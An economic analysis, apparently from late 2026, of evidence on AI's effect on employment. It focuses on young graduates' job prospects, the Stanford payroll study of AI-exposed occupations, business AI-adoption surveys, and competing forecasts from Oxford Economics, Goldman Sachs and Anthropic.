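Young graduates' average entry rate from 1976 to 2000 was 1.8% and their exit rate 47.0%. In the year to June 2025 the figures were 1.9% and 37.1%. That gives:

1976–2000: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 47.0) = 3.7%

2024–2025: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 37.1) = 4.9%

If only the exit rate from unemployment had changed, the graduate unemployment rate would be 4.6%, so slower exits account for about four-fifths of the increase. Graduates took longer to find jobs than earlier generations did, but didn't lose them much more often. For young people with only a high school education, the rates of losing and finding jobs were both almost the same as before 2001.

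Cline and Kaymak found that college graduates' rate of finding jobs had been falling since about 2000 and reached that of high school graduates around 2019. Olson found that recent graduates' unemployment rate overtook that of all workers in February 2019. Neither AI nor a single business cycle can explain a decline that began so long ago, but AI may have added to it in the past few years.

Part of graduates' apparent loss of advantage over other young people arises because unemployment figures exclude people who have stopped looking for work. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, found that the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell from 78.5% in 2006 to 75.9% in 2025, which held down their unemployment rate. The share of graduates with jobs was 10.6 points higher than that of non-graduates in 2006 and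 10.7 points higher in 2025, so by that measure graduates had lost none of their advantage. The fall in non-graduates' participation does not explain why graduates' own unemployment rose after 2022.

Remote work is another candidate. Liberty Street Economics' *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) argues that managers find it hard to train beginners at a distance and therefore hire fewer of them. It estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent increase in unemployment among young graduates. The increase in question is a small one, from an average of 3.1% in 2017 to 2019 to 3.7% in 2022 to 2025 for graduates under 29, according to CBS News. So remote work would account for:

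64% × 0.6 = 0.4 percentage points

That helps explain why graduates were worse off than before the pandemic. It does less to explain the rise between late 2022 and early 2025, since remote work had already spread by then and some employers were calling people back to the office.

### What happens when there are more graduates to place

The brief's remaining argument was that there were simply more graduates. Since 2019, their share of Americans aged 22 to 27 had grown from 32% to 35%. In the Eurozone, the share of people aged 25 to 29 with a university education had grown from 39% to 45% by 2024. If the number of young people stayed the same, the number of graduates rose by:

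United States: 35 ÷ 32 = 1.09, or 9% more

Eurozone: 45 ÷ 39 = 1.15, or 15% more

This is why Oxford Economics gave supply more weight in the Eurozone.

Suppose the jobs held by young American graduates had not increased at all. Take 100 young people, and assume that every graduate wants to work. In 2019, 32 were graduates, and at an unemployment rate of 3.6% about 30.8 of them had jobs. With 35 graduates and the same 30.8 jobs, unemployment would be:

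(35 − 30.8) ÷ 35 = 12%

Actual graduate unemployment in August 2025 was 4.9%, so most of the additional graduates had found work of some kind. For the rate to reach 4.9%, the number of employed graduates had to grow by 8% while the number of graduates grew by 9%. A small shortfall in jobs can therefore raise unemployment noticeably.

Graduates can also take jobs that don't require a degree. This is what the New York Fed calls underemployment, and it affected 42.5% of recent graduates at the end of 2025, the highest share since 2020. The share was 42.5% again in the third quarter of 2026, even as unemployment fell, so some of the improvement may have come from graduates settling for such jobs. Each additional graduate also means one fewer young person without a degree, so the number of young people looking for work needn't change. A growing supply of graduates raises unemployment only if graduates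 wait for jobs that require a degree or employers prefer other applicants for jobs that don't.

The main difficulty with the supply argument is timing, because a steady increase in graduates can't by itself cause a sudden jump in unemployment. A rise of three percentage points over about six years means roughly 1.5% more graduates each year. Unemployment among recent graduates shot up at the start of the pandemic in 2020, but by November 2022 it had fallen to 3.9%, close to the 3.6% of March 2019. It then rose by 1.6 percentage points in 28 months.

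It can do so when hiring slows. Start with 100 graduates in November 2022, of whom 96.1 have jobs. After 28 months of growth at 1.5% a year there are 103.5. If the number of jobs hasn't changed, unemployment is:

(103.5 − 96.1) ÷ 103.5 = 7.1%

To produce the 5.5% of March 2025, 97.8 graduates must have jobs:

103.5 × (1 − 5.5%) = 97.8

Graduate unemployment could have risen as it did without any fall in the number of jobs, if jobs for recent graduates grew by 1.8% while the number of graduates grew by 3.5%. The brief similarly argued that larger cohorts make graduate unemployment more sensitive to a slowdown in hiring.

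But the calculation doesn't show why jobs grew only half as fast. Cautious employers would produce that result, and so would companies that used AI for work they used to give beginners. The supply argument only reduces the amount of lost hiring that needs explaining.

Supply can also rise quickly in one subject. Olson reports that the number of computer science degrees more than doubled while openings shrank. Students who chose the subject when technology companies were hiring heavily graduated after that hiring had stopped. This kind of mismatch does not show up in national averages, and it could have caused a jump in unemployment even if software had not become more capable.

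### What Oxford Economics had said about graduates before

Waldron traces much of the news coverage of AI and struggling graduates to two reports, one from the New York Fed in April 2025 and one from Oxford Economics soon after. In its January brief, Oxford Economics was therefore arguing against a story it had helped to start.

Oxford Economics' *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (27 May 2025) attributed the rise in graduate unemployment mainly to a "structural shift" in technology hiring at a time of strong growth in the supply of workers. The firm thought some of the rise was a return to normal after the post-pandemic hiring surge, but also saw signs that AI was displacing entry-level positions at higher rates. Its author, senior economist Matthew Martin, called the data "some of the first evidence" for the concern that AI is eliminating such jobs, according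 to Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025).

Martin was more guarded in CBS News' *Rising number of college grads are unemployed, new research shows*, saying that companies might be getting more from their existing staff to avoid the cost of hiring, or using more AI, and that it looked like "a bit of both". Martin noted that employers weren't laying off recent graduates at higher rates than other workers, which agrees with Cline and Kaymak's finding that the problem is getting hired. Experienced computer scientists were doing well, and the weakness was mostly among beginners whose routine work AI already did well.

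The May and January papers agree on the growing supply of graduates and the after-effects of pandemic hiring. They disagree about whether the rise in graduate unemployment was structural or cyclical, and about how far the graduate figures are evidence of AI's effects. The disagreement is partly due to scope, since Martin studied American graduates and their dependence on one industry, while the brief covered several countries. The data had also changed, as Oxford Economics put the graduate unemployment rate at close to 6% in April 2025, and by the summer it appeared to be falling. That fall was temporary, so it was a poor reason to drop the earlier explanation.

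Oxford Economics returned to the supply explanation on 23 February 2026. It reported that unemployment was rising faster in occupations exposed to AI, especially among younger workers, but that most of this reflected a growing supply of workers, with AI-driven layoffs playing only a small part. This is closer to a compromise between the two papers than a repeat of the brief, because it accepts that exposed occupations were doing worse. It is also hard to apply to new graduates, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't belong to any occupation.

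## Evidence on young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Layoff counts don't include jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave. These cuts are the main challenge to the brief's argument that AI had little effect on jobs through the end of 2025.

The best-known evidence comes from Stanford University economists, who found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in other jobs. They also found no widespread loss of jobs, which agrees with the Oxford Economics brief. The gap among young workers is probably real in office industries, but nobody knows how much of it AI caused.

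### How a company can shrink without layoffs

Suppose an insurer has 100 junior clerks, and 30% of them leave each year for promotions, other jobs or further study. It normally hires 30 replacements. Once AI can handle the simplest claims, the insurer hires only 20 a year.

| Year | Junior clerks at the start | Leave | Hired | Junior clerks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
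| 2 | 90 | 27 | 20 | 83 |
| 3 | 83 | 25 | 20 | 78 |

After three years the insurer has 22% fewer junior clerks. It hasn't dismissed anyone or announced any job cuts, so Challenger, Gray & Christmas has nothing to count. The number of clerks leaving has also fallen, because there are fewer clerks. The applicants who would otherwise have got those jobs lose out, and they have no way of knowing it.

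The insurer has no layoffs to explain to investors, so it has no reason to exaggerate AI's role. But it also doesn't say why it hired fewer clerks, and it might have done so because it expected a bad year. Researchers have to infer the cause by looking at which jobs are disappearing.

In North America, the drop in hiring was already larger than the change in layoffs. In Canada, the layoff rate in the three months to November 2025 was 9% below its 2017–2019 average, while the hiring rate was 22% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

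### How exposure studies work

Researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up, and sort them into five groups. Software developers, bank tellers and receptionists rank high, and construction workers rank low. In one widely used ranking, the language model GPT-4 rated the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government database.

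Next, they compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose the number of young people in exposed jobs falls from 1,000 to 900, while the number in less exposed jobs grows from 1,000 to 1,050. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also employ 1,050 young people, so the shortfall is:

1 − (900 ÷ 1,050) = 14%

This comparison estimates AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which nobody can observe.

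Some studies also remove shocks common to a whole firm by comparing jobs within the same company in the same month. Without this step, a comparison would overstate AI's effect if young people in exposed jobs were more likely to work at companies that had a bad year. If our insurer loses a large customer and cuts its least exposed jobs by 10% and its most exposed ones by 20%, the most exposed jobs decline by 1 − (0.80 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 11% relative to the least exposed. This method can't remove a shock that affects one occupation at every company, such as a glut of new programmers.

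### What the Stanford economists found

Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued that AI's gains were already visible in productivity, wrote the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

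Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure follows from those two numbers:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

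The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs, whether they resigned or lost them, fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones. Mass dismissals would have raised that rate. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using the AI company Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic separates uses that automate a task from those that help a person do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10% lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automating use. The figure was about 4% for people aged 26 to 30 and generally smaller for older groups. Helping uses had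 no such association with job losses among the young. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would fall mainly on occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

The headline figures from the three versions are not directly comparable. The first figure was a 13% relative decline, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 version raised to 16%. Both estimates removed shocks common to a firm. The third version's 19% comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in 11 months, rather than the six points between 13% and 19%.

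### Why the national job mix barely moved

The Yale Budget Lab and Brookings researchers who found that the mix of jobs began changing faster before ChatGPT's release took a broader approach. They reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. They measured how far the mix of jobs shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If two of every 100 workers switched from clerical work to nursing, for example, the mix would have shifted by 2%.

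Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix of jobs was changing faster than in the past, but not by much. In a later update, the Budget Lab again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix was changing somewhat faster soon after AI's launch than it did with earlier technologies, but that the overall pattern resembled the one seen when computers and the internet spread.

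The Yale and Stanford findings are easy to reconcile because young people hold so few of the jobs. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than 10% of employees, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. Take 1,000 employees and assume that 100 are in this age group:

Young people in exposed jobs at the start: 57

If those jobs had kept pace: 57 × 1.10 = 63

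Actual number in June 2026: 57 × 0.89 = 51

The shortfall is at most 12 jobs in 1,000. A change that small could easily go undetected in a national measure of the job mix, especially because companies were still hiring experienced people.

But a 1.2% shortfall in a sample of up to 5 million people could mean as many as 60,000 missing hires, which would be similar to the 54,836 announced job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in all of 2025. The comparison is loose, because the shortfall built up over three and a half years and AI may not have caused all of it.

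### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version came out. The table shows how much accounting for the main rival explanations reduces the gap in employment growth between 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations and those in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that have been in the data since 2018.

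| Explanation the estimate allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, by share of job ads offering it | −15.2 |
| Remote work, by whether the job can be done at home | −17.3 |
| Education | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work (job ads) and education together | −8.0 |

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, accept that young workers in exposed fields are struggling but call the AI diagnosis "flawed". They argue that interest rates, which began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release, are a better explanation.

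Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed jobs more. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. These are good replies, but the first depends on a measure of interest-rate sensitivity that is based on events before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods. It could miss the effect of higher rates on software companies.

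The decline also seems to start too early for AI to explain it well, since few companies had done much with AI in early 2023. The Stanford team re-examined the timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). According to Olson's *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026), the team found that the decline becomes statistically clear only from 2024, that something else probably caused part of the earlier drop, and that AI is unlikely to be the sole cause. A decline starting in 2024 fits the spread of AI better than one starting the month after ChatGPT came out.

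The gap shrinks only slightly when researchers leave out technology companies, and it hardly changes when they leave out computer occupations. This suggests that over-hiring by technology companies is not the main explanation.

The pandemic distorted the comparison. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment in the exposed jobs well below its 2018–2019 level, which a simple correction of pandemic hiring would not explain. But the two groups had already diverged sharply once without generative AI, so something other than AI could have caused the later divergence too.

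Remote work may discourage employers from hiring beginners, and it is harder to rule out as an explanation because many jobs that people can do at home are also exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job ads and found that AI's association with junior hiring shrinks considerably once they account for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied nearly the same method to the ADP records and got the opposite result. When they considered AI exposure alone, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. When they also controlled for remote work, the fall was 1.5 points. The disagreement must come from the data or from how each team defines a junior, since the ADP study uses age and the other study uses the seniority of the role. The ADP records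 also show slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do at home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work can't explain the whole gap.

The choice of exposure measure matters less. The Stanford team tried five others, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 10% to 13% on each. But all these measures tend to rank office jobs highly, so some other problem specific to office jobs could still explain the decline.

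The most serious objection is that education may explain part of the gap. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap in half. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well gives an estimate of −8 points with a standard error of 5.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from −19 to +3, so it includes zero.

Generative AI is best at the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so a high share of graduates in an occupation may be another sign that AI can do the work. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. But if graduates' prospects were worsening for other reasons, as their slower job-finding since about 2000 suggests, the larger estimate includes the effects of a problem that began long before generative AI. The share of graduates can't explain the whole gap, which also appears in occupations where fewer than 30%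 of workers have a degree.

### How far the result depends on the ADP data

The within-firm estimates are weaker than the headline figure. In the August 2026 revision, they show relative declines of about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next. When the economists applied the first version's stricter sample rules to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was less than half its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero, but the estimate for the next fifth held up.

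Brynjolfsson and his co-authors disclose this and explain that they now prefer the simpler 19% figure because it requires no modelling choices. The 19% figure does avoid those choices, but it also includes the effects of company-wide shocks, which the earlier figures excluded. For judging AI's effect, the smaller estimates deserve at least as much weight.

Another reason for doubt is that the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between young people in the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government. The survey's estimate isn't clearly different from zero.

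The disagreement is mostly about one part of the economy:

| Industries | Gap in ADP records | Gap in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

In the office industries where people most expect AI to matter, two independent sources show almost the same result. In schools, hospitals and government, the survey suggests that exposed jobs for young people grew much faster than unexposed ones, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may exaggerate this difference. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

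Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found the same pattern in data on 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a company as adopting generative AI if it advertised for people to introduce it. Junior employment at these companies fell sharply compared with others because they hired more slowly, while senior employment barely changed. Comparing adopters with other companies tests AI's effect more directly than comparing occupations by their exposure to it. But adopters may also differ from other companies in other ways. For example, they could be hiring fewer juniors to pay for AI specialists.

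Swedish researchers had records for the country's entire workforce up to June 2025, so they didn't need to rely on a sample that might be unusual. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. That is close to the lower of Stanford's two within-firm estimates. The researchers attributed the overall fall in Swedish job ads mainly to a weak economy.

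### France and Canada in 2026

The Banque de France, the French central bank, published a similar finding on 8 October 2026. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that since late 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

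Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in permanent hires among people aged 21 to 29 at 75,000 a year. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending too, which can offset the drop in hiring, so the figure does not represent 75,000 lost jobs. Total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

Remote work also complicates the evidence from France. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and notes that the jobs people do remotely tend to be easier to automate. It would be a mistake to attribute the entire fall to AI.

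Canada provides the best counterexample. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that companies were hiring less, again regardless of exposure. If AI were the main reason for the decline in hiring, hiring should have fallen more in exposed jobs. A later Statistics Canada study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI caused the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

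Mehdi and Frenette noted that some trends began before AI was widely available, and that trade tensions with the United States and rapid population changes could explain others. The Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it harder and harder to get work.

### Where the findings contradict the brief

The Oxford Economics brief cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that unemployment had risen more in occupations with higher AI exposure. Oxford Economics thought this correlation could reflect budget shifts rather than AI replacing workers.

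A budget shift could also explain much of the Stanford pattern. A company can free up money for software without paying severance by leaving junior posts empty. But a budget shift does less to explain why the pattern differs between jobs where AI automates work and jobs where it helps workers. Companies pay for AI in both, so junior hiring should fall in both, unless they spend far more where AI can automate the work.

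The evidence on hiring contradicts the brief's reasoning. Oxford Economics took the small number of job cuts attributed to AI as a sign that AI had done little, but that number doesn't count companies hiring fewer juniors. The brief also attributed young graduates' difficulties to the economic cycle. That explanation is incomplete, because a general slowdown doesn't easily explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI fell so far behind others their age.

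The Stanford economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. This weakens a possible cyclical explanation for the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hit that age group harder.

This evidence is consistent with the brief's central claim that AI wasn't replacing workers on a significant scale. None of the Stanford, Yale or French researchers found a large effect on total employment, and the Canadian results support the claim even more strongly.

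The Stanford findings also give some support to Oxford Economics' suspicion that companies use AI as cover for layoffs. If AI mainly reduces hiring, it would be unusual for it to cause a company to dismiss thousands of experienced people. But the layoffs attributed to AI in 2025 were a tiny part of that year's total, so even if AI caused all of them, they would hardly have changed the rate at which people left exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations.

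## How the forecast of gradual change has fared

So far, AI's effect on jobs appears to have been small and to have fallen mostly on young people trying to get hired. In January 2026, Oxford Economics doubted that AI would greatly raise unemployment over the next few years and, as Lichtenberg reported, expected changes in the job market to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". The firm saw a larger disruption as a risk but not inevitable, according to Workplace Insight.

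The forecast was right for its first eleven months. US unemployment fell from 4.4% in December 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, although AI systems became far more capable in that time. But one reason for the forecast, that AI use had stalled at large companies, was soon out of date. Goldman Sachs expects AI layoffs to come mainly in recessions, and there wasn't one in 2026.

### Whether AI use at large firms had stalled

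Ben May told NewsNation that "some surveys" suggested AI use had recently stalled in larger US firms. He probably meant the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the source of a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025.

The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The full panel has 1.2 million businesses, so each one answers once every twelve weeks. The programmer Simon Willison redrew Apollo's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use peaked at around 14% in July 2025 and fell to about 12% by the end of the summer.

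That was weak evidence of a stall. The fall lasted a couple of months, and AI use among firms of all sizes had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a San Francisco Fed note (Allen, 2026). The question also covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". An insurer that used AI to settle claims would answer yes, but one that used it only to write job advertisements could answer no.

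In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. The estimate for all firms jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), so the old and new figures do not form a continuous series. Under the new wording, AI use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Among all employers, it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

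The Census Bureau has since changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI. In the first two surveys with the new name, 24.2% and then 25.0% of firms answered yes, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Oxford Economics couldn't have known in January how fast large firms would take up AI that year, but on 23 February, less than seven weeks after the brief, its US team already described adoption as low but "proceeding briskly". Businesses' own plans predicted adoption better than the supposed stall did. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to government research reported by TechInformed.

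### How many firms use AI, and how much they use it

Estimates of how many companies use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the surveys cover different businesses and define use differently.

| Source | Share using AI | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | 25% of US employers | Any use in the past two weeks |
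| Ramp, September 2026 | 56% of its US business customers | A payment to an AI supplier that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | 69% of firms in four countries | An executive's report that the firm uses AI |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents' organisations | Regular use in at least one business function |

Ramp provides spending-management software to companies, so its figure leaves out businesses that aren't its customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the figure also omits free tools and AI features built into other software. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

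The size of the firms that adopt AI matters for jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms that used AI last winter employed 32% of workers. Use also varied by industry. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that in early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% in retail.

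None of these figures measures how much work AI does. If one person in an insurer's marketing department drafts a leaflet with a chatbot, the insurer counts as a user, just like a competitor whose software settles half its claims. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which in a 40-hour week is:

1.5 ÷ 40 = 4%

Their staff may use it far more, but this is a long way from handing over whole jobs.

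Wider use of AI hasn't led more businesses to report changes in their employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok found that 94.6% reported no change in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7% did two years later. The number of firms using AI at least doubled over those two years. Oxford Economics therefore had good reason to conclude in its May tracker that how deeply firms used AI mattered more than how many used it.

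### What Oxford Economics forecast later in 2026

On 19 March 2026, Oxford Economics argued in *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* that AI would cause mass unemployment only if it both produced huge productivity gains and mainly replaced workers instead of helping them. If AI replaces people but saves little work overall, few people lose their jobs. If it saves a lot of work but mostly by making people better at their jobs, companies may keep those people and produce more.

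Oxford Economics thought neither condition likely, though it acknowledged that AI might be better than earlier technologies at automating jobs. A companion summary, *AI dystopia isn't just around the corner* (2026), put the likely productivity gain at around 3% over the next decade.

Oxford Economics also expected governments and central banks to respond. If AI lowers companies' costs and puts people out of work, inflation should fall, which lets the central bank cut interest rates. Cheaper borrowing encourages people to spend, and companies hire to meet the demand. This argument is reasonable but depends on AI lowering inflation. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports US inflation of 3.7% in late 2026, which would make it harder for a central bank to cut rates. Lower rates may also create jobs for builders without helping dismissed claims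 clerks.

The May tracker complicated the forecast of gradual change. Hiring and layoffs had both risen in the information sector while employment barely changed, and Oxford Economics thought this foreshadowed wider restructuring as AI spread to other industries. If it is right, unemployment could stay low while many people have to change jobs. The labour economist Guy Berger made a similar forecast in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He expects a long series of changes, each of which may be quick and unpleasant for the people involved, but not persistent mass unemployment.

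Oxford Economics still assumed in May that AI would help more workers than it displaced. By August it was offering clients three alternatives to its main forecast. In "Breakthrough", companies adopt AI quickly and displaced workers find new jobs. "Disruption" has similar productivity gains, but displaced workers struggle to find new jobs and structural unemployment rises. In "Disappointment", adoption and productivity fall short of what investors expect. In the invitation to its August webinar, *Which AI future are you planning for?* (2026), Oxford Economics called the scale of AI's economic impact "deeply uncertain", a less confident tone than it had taken in March.

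### The 2023 study for Cognizant

Oxford Economics had once included large-scale displacement in its calculations. In 2023, the technology services company Cognizant paid it to estimate generative AI's effect on the US economy over ten years, and *The Economic Impact of Generative AI in the US* (2023) describes the method.

Two economists judged how far AI could automate each of 1,400 work tasks, and Cognizant's experts then revised their answers. A computer model extended these judgements to about 18,000 tasks. Oxford Economics combined the tasks into a score for each occupation, showing how many fewer hours its work would need if every company adopted AI. It then multiplied this by the share of companies it expected to do so. For marketing managers in business services in 2027, the sum was:

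35.5% × 21.3% = 7.6%

It used these results to estimate how many people in each occupation would be displaced. It assumed that displaced workers would take about 38 weeks on average to find new jobs, based on surveys of people who had lost theirs. In two of its three scenarios, 11% of the displaced workers left the labour market.

Adoption has been at least as fast as that example implied. A quarter of all US employers were using AI by November 2026, compared with the 21.3% that Oxford Economics had predicted for business services in 2027. The comparison is loose because the Census Bureau counts all kinds of AI. But mass displacement hasn't followed. A likely reason is that most adopters use AI for only a few tasks, whereas Oxford Economics assumed in its model that every adopter would save all the hours the technology allowed.

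The study doesn't flatly contradict the January brief, because it covered a decade rather than a few years and Oxford Economics didn't model the new jobs that might absorb displaced workers. Still, the firm moved from treating saved hours as a source of displacement to assuming that AI would mostly help people work. Cognizant, which sells technology services, also made the final decision on many of the study's task ratings.

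### The rival forecasts

The most alarming well-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in May 2025. The table compares it with later ones.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years |
| Oxford Economics | January 2026 | AI unlikely to push unemployment up heavily | "The next few years" |
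| Anthropic | September 2026 | Up to one in five white-collar jobs could go, among three levels of disruption | Four years |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced, with slower hiring lowering employment by another 3% | The transition to AI, about a decade |

Amodei has since sounded less certain that automation leads to unemployment. By May 2026 he was citing the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce. He suggested that if AI took over nine-tenths of a job, people would all work on the remaining tenth, as Lichtenberg reported. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the company still considered a severe shock possible. *How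 AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes the scenarios it published two months later.

Goldman's estimate has also changed. In August 2025, its economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong put displacement at 6% to 7% of workers, within a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026, Briggs put it at about 9%, or 15 million people over a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, notes that Briggs first described these people as "reallocated to new positions" and later as displaced. Goldman assumed a 15% productivity gain both times.

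That assumption explains much of the gap between Goldman and Oxford Economics. Goldman has 9% of workers displaced for a 15% productivity gain. Applying the same ratio to the 3% gain that Oxford Economics expects gives:

3% × (9 ÷ 15) = 1.8% of workers

Out of 160 million payroll jobs, that is about 2.9 million people, compared with more than 14 million in Goldman's forecast. Even if the two firms agreed on how companies treat their workers, their forecasts could still differ widely because they disagree about how much work AI will save.

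Displacement also isn't the same as unemployment, since most people who lose a job find another. If Goldman's 9% lost their jobs evenly over ten years, and each took the 38 weeks in the Cognizant study to find work, the unemployment rate would be higher by:

0.9% a year × (38 ÷ 52) = 0.7 percentage points

Oxford Economics could fairly say that its forecast had survived an increase of that size. Amodei's lower figure of 10% is another matter. Raising unemployment from 4% to 10% at the same speed of re-employment would require companies to displace this many workers each year:

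6% ÷ (38 ÷ 52) = 8.2%

That is almost as many in a year as Goldman expects in a decade. The real number could be lower, because people would take longer to find work when so many others were looking, but the shock Amodei warns of would still be far faster than the one Goldman forecasts.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter on 13 July 2026 urging institutions to prepare for AI's economic effects. The letter was four sentences long and gave no estimate of job losses. It warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring large-scale job displacement, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter is consistent with the January brief, which covered a shorter period and acknowledged the same risk.

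### Why automation layoffs might wait for a recession

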